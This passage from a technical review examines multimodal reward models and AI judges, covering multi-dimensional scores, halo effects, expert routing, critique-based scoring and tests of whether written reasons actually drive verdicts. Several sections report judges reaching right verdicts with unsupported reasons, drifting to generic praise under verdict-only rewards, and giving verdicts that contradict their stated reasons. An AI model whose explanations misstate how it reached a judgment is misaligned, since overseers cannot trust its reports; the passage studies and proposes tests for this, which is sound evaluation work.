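The full design improves macro accuracy by 9.1 points over a single score. A version that was not trained on which response won on each dimension still improves it by 5.1 points, even though little in that version tied its 21 scores to their names. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the scores measure what their names say.

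The single-score baseline also looks weak. Skywork-VL Reward reached 68.8 with the same backbone and a similar amount of data, so a developer who already has a well-trained scalar head should expect to gain less than 9.1 points. When trained on all its data, VL-MDR beats Skywork-VL Reward by 3.0 points on macro accuracy and 0.1 on overall accuracy, and takes almost the same time to run.

### Do the scores measure what their names suggest?

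Chen, Huang and colleagues checked how often the judges' labels for the three dimensions matched the overall verdict. Before filtering, all three matched in 64.3% of pairs, two in 26.1%, one in 9.0% and none in 0.5%. They take this as evidence that the labels are reliable.

It could equally be a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects their ratings of separate qualities. The judges' instructions make this likely, because they told each judge to give all its dimension verdicts and the overall verdict in one answer, avoid ties, guess when uncertain, and base the overall verdict mainly on the dimensions. If two responses both give a count of three, a judge that has to pick a winner on counting may well pick the one it prefers overall.

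Scores for different traits can also correlate because a response that is better in one way is often better in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates this from the halo effect for twelve AI judges of essays. The raw correlations between their scores for different traits were 0.48 to 0.79, but most of this reflected real differences between strong and weak essays. After a statistical model accounted for those differences, some halo remained, with an average correlation of 0.26 and a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

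Whichever explanation is right, the labels give VL-MDR few chances to learn how its dimensions differ. The percentages above imply that about 189,000 of 1.24 million dimension labels failed to match the overall verdict, and many of those were ties. The paper reports tie rates for six dimensions:

| Dimension | Ties |
|---|---|
| Attribute and celebrity recognition | 44.7% |
| Numeric calculation | 19.2% |
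| Object location | 18.3% |
| Object counting | 17.4% |
| Single-object attribute | 4.7% |
| Geometry | 0.7% |

(The paper's text describes ties as almost absent in both mathematical dimensions, but its figures show this only for geometry.) These six dimensions alone contain about 78,000 ties. If few overall verdicts were ties, at most 9% of all labels favored the response that lost overall. Those labels teach a model to score a response high on one dimension and low on another, for example high on location and low on counting. Location and single-object attributes are especially hard to separate, because about 73% of pairs with a location label also have an attribute label.

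The third loss adds to the problem because, when it widens the gap in favor of A, it raises all three of A's scores and lowers all three of B's, including location, where B was right. The second loss penalizes this only once B's lead on location, measured before the logistic function, falls below 0.3. In the example that lead is 1.8, so most of it could disappear without a penalty.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, developed a way to measure this kind of overlap in AI judges. They take texts that people scored the same on one dimension, such as relevance, and split them into a half whose scores on other dimensions are close to the relevance score and a half whose scores are far from it. A judge that keeps the dimensions apart should agree with people equally well on both halves. For at least some dimensions, every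 judge they tested did significantly worse on the half where the scores were far apart. For GPT-5.4-mini, which had the best results overall, the average difference in correlation between the halves was 0.20 on news summaries, and its average correlation with people's scores was only 0.48.

Li and Chaturvedi found that asking about one dimension at a time isn't a reliable remedy, although *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends it because of halo effects. Rating all dimensions together raised the average difference from 0.16 to 0.21 for one model but barely changed it for two others. Telling judges to ignore the other dimensions barely helped. Deleting irrelevant remarks from a judge's written reasoning before it gave a score reduced the difference by about 0.02. These judges rated single texts without images, so the size of the effect may differ for VL-MDR's judges.

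Agreement among the three judges doesn't show that their scores are correct, because they can share a bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges ignore irrelevant changes and respond to changes in the quality they are supposed to judge. The judges they tested scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

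Chen, Huang and colleagues report no experiment that tests whether a dimension score tracks its named quality. The easiest check would be VL-MDR's accuracy on held-out dimension labels, which they don't report, but any halo effect in the labels would also affect that result. Edited responses would be a better test, since correcting only the bicycle count should change the counting score but not the location score. A developer can also correlate the score gaps on each pair of dimensions over a few thousand comparisons. If the counting and location gaps almost always move together, the two dimensions are effectively a single score.

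The downstream results don't show a benefit from the dimensions either. The researchers used several reward models to select training pairs for the same vision-language model. The model scored 68.3 on WildVision when trained on VL-MDR's pairs and 68.2 when trained on Skywork-VL Reward's, and the two versions tied on a hallucination benchmark.

### Why a weight is not a judgment

A weight of 0.51 on counting shows that the model treated the question as a counting question, but not whether the count in either response is correct. Two studies of text reward models explore this distinction with a mixture of experts, in which several small scoring heads (the experts) each score the response and a router sets their weights from the prompt. The experts have no names during training and learn only from ordinary comparisons.

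*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, June 2026) found that such experts normally end up largely redundant. The router spread its weight almost evenly across them, and their score gaps had an average correlation of 0.59. The researchers then added penalties that encouraged the router to rely on few experts per prompt while using all of them about equally often overall, and that discouraged correlation between the experts' score gaps. The correlation fell to 0.01. On Reddit questions from four known categories, the share of an expert's most typical prompts from a single category rose from 61% to 85%. Accuracy dropped from 72.9% to 70.2%.

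They named these experts by summarizing the prompts with the highest weights. Their August 2026 study, *Beyond Routing Weights*, points out that this reveals which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. It proposes using each expert's contribution to the gap instead:

contribution = weight × (expert's score for A − expert's score for B)

This is the last column of the bicycle table. For each expert, the researchers took the ten pairs with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and had a language model describe what those pairs had in common. The descriptions now included preferences, such as "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies."

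On the Reddit data, when typical pairs for the same set of experts were chosen by contribution, the expert preferred the same response as the whole model in 93% of pairs, compared with 78% when they were chosen by weight. With either method, removing the expert changed which response the model preferred in only about 8% of pairs, because the remaining experts usually preferred the same one. Even an accurate description of the largest contributor may therefore not explain why that response won.

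The study also shows that high agreement between the experts and the whole model can be misleading. Without any penalties, they agreed 99.8% of the time because the experts had all learned nearly the same reward direction. VL-MDR's high agreement between dimension labels and overall verdicts could have a similar cause. Even with the penalties, some experts still overlapped. On a second dataset, three of the 20 received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints."

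Users of VL-MDR can run the removal test without rerunning the model. In the bicycle example, leaving out counting gives A 0.23 and B 0.36. This reverses the verdict, so counting was necessary for A to win. If no single removal changes the winner, the explanation should name several dimensions instead of just the largest.

### Checking each answer against people

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores generated images and videos with a model that answers roughly 60 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the image is blurry or the hands have errors. This takes more than a single forward pass, but the researchers could check the scores. Each "yes" counts as 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. The researchers collected 5 million human answers to train the model, then fitted the weights to human preferences with logistic regression.

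Xu and colleagues could measure accuracy for each dimension because people had answered the same questions. They also measured whether answers to related questions were consistent. For example, an image judged "very clear" should also be judged "clear".

| Dimension | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | |
| Composition | 97.9 | 78.8 |
| Quality | 98.2 | 81.1 |
| Fidelity | 98.3 | 80.9 |
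| Safety | 99.1 | 83.9 |
| **Videos** | | |
| Stability | 97.4 | 64.8 |
| Motion | 99.9 | 75.4 |
| Physics | 88.2 | 68.1 |
| Preservation of shapes | 99.8 | 72.0 |

The answers are almost perfectly consistent but often wrong, which is another reason not to treat consistency as evidence that a score measures what it is named for. On some questions, the model did far worse than these averages. It agreed with people only 26% of the time on whether hands were essentially correct and 37% of the time on whether a video fully obeyed the laws of physics. Both questions ended up with a weight of zero, so these errors don't affect the reward, but they would mislead a user who read the answers as explanations.

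However, a quality can have a weight of zero and still matter to people. The first regression gave some questions negative weights, although a "yes" generally went with a higher preference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the answers. If sharp images also tend to have fine details, the regression can give the weight to either question. They set the negative weights to zero and refitted the rest. As a result, avoiding very coarse details has a weight of zero, although it correlates with human preference about as well as avoiding an unclear main subject, which has a nonzero weight.

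The question of whether an image matches its prompt has a weight of 2.35, more than all the other image questions combined (2.24). The rest of the list therefore has little effect when one of the two images matches the prompt much better. A separate model answers the prompt-matching question.

Separate scores can also help select training data. When Xu and colleagues trained a video generator on pairs chosen by total reward, its average reward rose from 4.30 to 4.52, but its score for following the prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.70. They then used only pairs in which the winner was at least as good on every dimension. The average reward reached 4.57 and the score for following the prompt reached 1.77, although the motion score still fell below its original level. VisionReward supplied both the training pairs and these scores, so human ratings would be needed to confirm the improvement.

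## Having the model write its reasons

A user who sees a low score for object counting learns that something is wrong with the count, but not what. A written reason can be more specific, such as "The response counts five bicycles, but the picture shows three." Whether such a sentence explains the score depends on how the text and the score are connected.

| Arrangement | What happens | Can the text affect the score? |
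|---|---|---|
| Critique-based reward model | The model writes a critique, then a scalar head reads it and scores the response | Yes |
| Generative judge with reasoning | The model writes its reasoning, then its verdict | Yes |
| Separate commentator | One model scores the response, and another writes about the score | No |

In a critique-based model or a judge, the score comes after the text and can depend on it. But the score can also depend directly on the image and the responses, which are still in the input, so the text may have little or no effect on the score.

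A commentator's text has no effect on the score it discusses. If a user asks GPT-4o why a scalar head gave two responses 2.1 and 0.7, those scores were final before GPT-4o wrote anything. Its answer is a guess that needs testing, for example by editing the responses and scoring them again. About half of RewardExplainer's reasons failed such tests. If a judge gives its verdict before its reasons, those reasons also had no effect on the verdict and need testing.

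### A critique that the scoring head reads

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, introduced a critique-based reward model for images and video. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking responses to about 30,000 prompts, and they wrote down their reasons. The model has two heads on one backbone. The usual next-word layer writes the critique, and a scalar head scores the response. Training works as follows:

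1. GPT-4o expands each annotator's brief reasons into a fuller critique, with instructions not to add new claims.
2. The next-word layer learns to write this critique from the prompt and the response.
3. The scalar head receives the prompt, the response and the expanded critique, and learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The model learns both tasks at once by training on the sum of their losses. When the model is used, there is no human critique, so it writes its own and the scalar head reads that instead.

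The head therefore never receives the model's own critiques during training. The researchers chose this so that poor early critiques wouldn't disturb the head, but the critiques it learns from are nearly always right, so training does little to teach it to discount wrong ones. Consistent with this, scoring a response several times with different sampled critiques made the model less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the occasional inaccurate critique.

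They tested four versions on 170 pairs. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Version | Multiple choice | Long answers | Short answers | Safety | Video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 90 | 70 | 79 | 69 | 70 | 75 |
| Trained on annotators' brief reasons | 83 | 92 | 68 | 69 | 80 | 79 |
| Trained on expanded critiques | 93 | 100 | 71 | 66 | 92 | 85 |
| Human critiques supplied in use | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 92 | 93 |

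The last two rows are good evidence that the critique affects the score, since only the critiques differ between them. On short answers, accuracy rises from 71% to 100%. On safety, it rises only from 66% to 69%, a difference of about one pair, since each category has roughly 30. For safety, either the head relies on something other than the critique or the human critiques don't distinguish the two responses.

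The annotators wrote their critiques while scoring and ranking the responses, so a critique probably reveals what they thought of the response overall. A head could therefore reach 93% by picking up only whether the critique was favorable, without weighing its individual points.

### Critiques that learn from the score

A model that learns to imitate good critiques won't necessarily write ones that help its scoring head. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) use text-only data to train a generator to write critiques that help with scoring. The generator writes evaluation criteria, an assessment of each response and a score out of 10. A second model reads all of this and outputs its own scores through a linear head.

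The generator's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the second model then assigns to the correct ranking. If one critique leads to a probability of 0.9 and another to 0.6, their rewards are −0.11 and −0.51, so the generator learns to write more critiques like the first.

This version was 82.8% accurate on RM-Bench, a text benchmark, compared with 75.7% for an ordinary scalar model. A version whose generator was rewarded for the accuracy of its own written scores reached 81.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.1-point difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

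When the written scores favored the wrong response, the linear head often still ranked the responses correctly. Lee, Bai and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the head uses the reasoning as evidence instead of copying the written score. But users who are shown the critique may read that a response deserves 4 out of 10 when the model ranked it first. The training also rewards a critique only for helping the second model, so the words may not affect the score in the way a human reader would expect.

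### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Judges such as R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards the final verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a judge with worthless reasoning will still be right half the time and receive the full reward when it is.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well judges' reasons match people's, using text-only data. They started from comparisons that human experts had explained in writing, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model matched the judge's reasons to the human ones and scored each match from 0 to 1. Each reason could be matched only once, so a judge couldn't cover several human reasons with one vague statement. Their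 metric, rationale consistency, is the total match score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all comparisons.

In one example, the prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product named Tips. The human expert preferred response B and gave four reasons:

- Response A never mentions the product's name.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
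- Response A exceeds the limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's list included three of the human reasons, for a consistency of 75%. The smaller o3-mini had a consistency of zero. It praised B's emojis and its heading, which gave the length as fewer than 100 characters, but it didn't check the actual length.

Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Two very different matching models gave almost the same results.

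Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its goals during training, which their results don't show.

They then trained judges with a combined reward:

reward = verdict (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) × quality of the reasons

The quality measure is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose humans gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The quality is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29. A judge with the wrong verdict scores 0 regardless of its reasons.

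| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The judges wrote more generic praise and cited less evidence, although they learned to pick the right response about as often during training. The combined reward also improved accuracy on new tests. With it, the larger of the two judges scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. The improvement in consistency mostly didn't carry over to creative writing, where consistency was only about 0.01 higher than the untrained model's.

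### Extending a small set of human critiques

Human critiques are expensive, so most preference data has none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use 12,000 text comparisons with human critiques to improve training on another 48,000 that have only labels. From the human critiques, one helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper checks the judge's critique and marks each point as correct, missing or wrong. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is

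F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With four key points, a critique that gets two right and omits the other two has a score of F = 4/6 = 0.67. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, F falls to 4/7 = 0.57. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λF for a correct one, where λ sets how much the critique counts.

When every sampled verdict for a pair is wrong, the judge learns nothing because all the rewards are equal. The judge then tries again with the key points and the marks for one failed critique, but without being told the right answer. If it succeeds, the new attempt replaces the failed one in training. After training, the judge works without the key points or marks.

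A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven text benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when it was trained on verdicts and format alone. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 69.2% and 65.9%.

Rationale consistency is an average over all comparisons, so it doesn't show how often a correct verdict comes with a bad critique. To measure this, Li, Wang and colleagues count a critique as unreliable if GPT-5.5 rates its agreement with the human critique's core arguments at 0.5 or lower. When the Gemma judge was trained with the critique score in its reward, 17% of its correct verdicts had unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without the score. Removing the score also lowered average accuracy by about 2 points.

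### Criteria that another model can use

Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, train a judge for images without any human critiques. Their judge, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the comparison. It then assesses the responses against the rubric and gives its verdict. A separate model, the proxy, receives the image, the question, both responses and the rubric, and chooses a response itself. The judge's reward is

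reward = ±1 for its own verdict ± 1 for the proxy's verdict + 0.5 for correct formatting

The plus signs apply to correct verdicts. A vague rubric that doesn't help the proxy therefore lowers the judge's reward even when the judge's verdict is correct.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.8 | – |
| New judge, no proxy | 72.2 | 85.3 |
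| New judge, with proxy | 75.2 | 85.6 |

The proxy adds 3 points on VL-RewardBench and almost nothing on Multimodal RewardBench. The new judge used about 50,000 training samples, a quarter as many as R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think.

The rubrics were also given to models that had played no part in the training. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 43.3% on VL-RewardBench with its own rubrics and 66.8% with the new judge's. It scored 66.4% with rubrics from the version trained without the proxy, so the proxy was not the main cause of the improvement.

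These rubrics contain information that other models can use. However, the judge writes each rubric after reading both responses, so a rubric could identify the winner, for example by asking for "the answer that correctly gives three bicycles". The experiment also shows only that the other models' verdicts follow the rubric, and the judge that wrote it may have chosen its own verdict in another way.

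### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons match human reasons. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the judge's verdict. If the emojis and the heading led o3-mini to choose response B, its explanation was faithful even though its consistency was zero. A judge that listed all four human reasons but chose B because of its emojis would have a consistency of 100% and an unfaithful explanation. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to remove the emojis and run the judge again.

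In one experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons, and it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Reasons that match people's therefore need not determine the verdict, even when the judge writes them before the verdict.

Training for agreement could make some problems harder to notice. A judge that favors long responses might write "Response B is more detailed", which would alert a careful reviewer. After training, the same judge might list specific errors in response A while still relying partly on length. The gains on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to stylistic features, suggest that the judgments also improved, but they don't show which reasons produced any particular verdict.

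Useful critiques aren't necessarily faithful either. Li, Wang and colleagues found that their judge's critiques helped other models improve their answers more than critiques from judges trained in other ways did. This is evidence that the critiques identify real faults, but those faults may not have determined the judge's verdict.

### Swapping the critique

With a critique-based model, a tester can measure the effect of the critique directly by changing it, keeping the image, question and response the same, and running the scalar head again. Suppose the photograph shows three bicycles and the response is "Three, all leaning against the railing". The tester would change only the critique of that response and compare the new score with the original.

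| Critique | Score |
|---|---|
| Original: "The count of three matches the picture." | 2.1 |
| Reworded: "The picture does show three bicycles, as stated." | 2.0 |
| Opposite: "The count of three does not match the picture." | 0.8 |
| Wrong number: "The count of five matches the picture." | 2.0 |

Rewording the critique changes the score by 0.1, a rough baseline for the effect of harmless changes. Reversing its judgment lowers the score by 1.3, so the score depends on the critique. If the score had stayed near 2, the critique would have had little influence, and showing it to a user as the reason for the score would have been misleading.

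The last row tests whether the stated reason affects the score. Its critique approves of a number that isn't in the response, yet the score hardly changes. In this example, the score depends on the critique's approval rather than the count. It would be faithful to say that the model scored this response highly because its critique was favorable, but there is not yet any support for saying that it did so because the count was right.

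To test many pairs automatically, a tester can exchange the critiques of the two responses. Call the reward gap with the original critiques g₁ and the gap after the exchange g₂. As in the crossed test with two images, half the difference is the part of the gap that follows the critiques, and half the sum is the part that stays with the responses. If g₁ = 1.4 and g₂ = −1.0, then

critique part = (1.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.2

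response part = (1.4 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.2

A critique swapped in from another response may refer to words that the response doesn't contain, which makes the input unnatural. Changing a single claim is therefore better for explaining one score, though swapping is better for measuring how much a model relies on its critiques in general. *MM-RLHF* ran a rough version of this test by substituting human critiques for the model's own, but it replaced the whole text, so the results can't show which claims mattered.

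The same method works for a judge with open weights. The tester alters the reasoning, has the model continue from there, and compares the probabilities of the two verdicts before and after the change.

If the score follows the critique, the tester should next find out what produced the critique. The model may write "matches the picture" about any confident answer. To check, the tester can replace the photograph with a version that shows five bicycles and have the model write a new critique of the same response. If the model still writes that "three" matches the picture, the critique doesn't depend on the number of bicycles shown. The critique would then give a false account of how the model judged the response, even though the score depends on it.

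### Teaching a fast scorer

Written reasoning is slow, so some developers use a reasoning model as a teacher to train another model that scores immediately. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) does this for generated images, scoring them on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well they match the prompt. Its 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about an image and then assigns a probability to each possible score. Probabilities of 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5 give an expected score of 4.2.

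The student, with 9 billion parameters, learns to output the same probabilities without any reasoning and without training on the teacher's text. Its score comes from the probabilities of its single output token. This takes as little compute as a separate scalar head, and the score is equally unexplained. The table shows how often each model agreed with human preferences on the researchers' own test set.

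| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | – |
| 9B, trained on human scores without reasoning | 74.6% | 1 |
| 9B, trained to reason for itself | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9B student | 88.6% | 1 |

The teacher's reasoning is not a reliable explanation of the student's score, even though the student is nearly as accurate as the teacher. Showing it to users is like using a separate commentator, because the text can't have affected the score. The student learned which scores to give, not how the teacher arrived at them, and may use quite different features of the image. Despite their similar accuracy, the two models could disagree on up to 22% of pairs.

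The teacher's reasoning may not fully explain its own score either. Part of the teacher's training adjusts the score directly towards the human one, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this can weaken the connection between the reasoning and the score. They believe this happens in a minority of cases.

The teacher's reasons are still a sensible source of hypotheses about the student. Suppose the teacher writes that a hand has six fingers. A tester can correct the hand, leave the rest of the image unchanged and score the edited image with both models. If the teacher's score rises by 0.8 and the student's by 0.1, the reason may explain the teacher's score but not the student's. Repeating this with a few hundred edits would show which kinds of reason also explain the student's scores.

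*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text and makes the model smaller instead. A teacher with 32 billion parameters is told which of two images people preferred, then writes its reasons. The researchers give these reasons back to the teacher without the human preference, and keep them only if it picks the image people preferred. About 72% pass. A student with 8 billion parameters learns from these to write reasons and then scores, without being told the preference.

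The student picked the better generated image in 64.2% of pairs on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 57.4% for a student of the same size that learned from the teacher without this procedure. Because the student writes its reasons before its scores, the reasons can affect the scores, and a tester can check whether they do by altering the reasons.

However, the student learns from text written to justify a known answer. Lee, Bai and colleagues avoided training a model that sees the answer, partly because it might invent justifications. The filter in *RationalRewards* removes reasons that don't lead to the human preference, but a reason that invents a flaw in the losing image could still pass the filter.

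Other developers combine fast scoring and reasoning in one system. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a judge that writes out its reasoning only for some inputs, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) puts a fast scoring mode and a slow reasoning mode in the same backbone. If a user asks for reasons after the fast mode has produced a score, the slow mode can write them, but those reasons could not have affected the score. A team that uses such a system should record which mode produced each score, so that it knows which explanations still need testing on the fast scorer.
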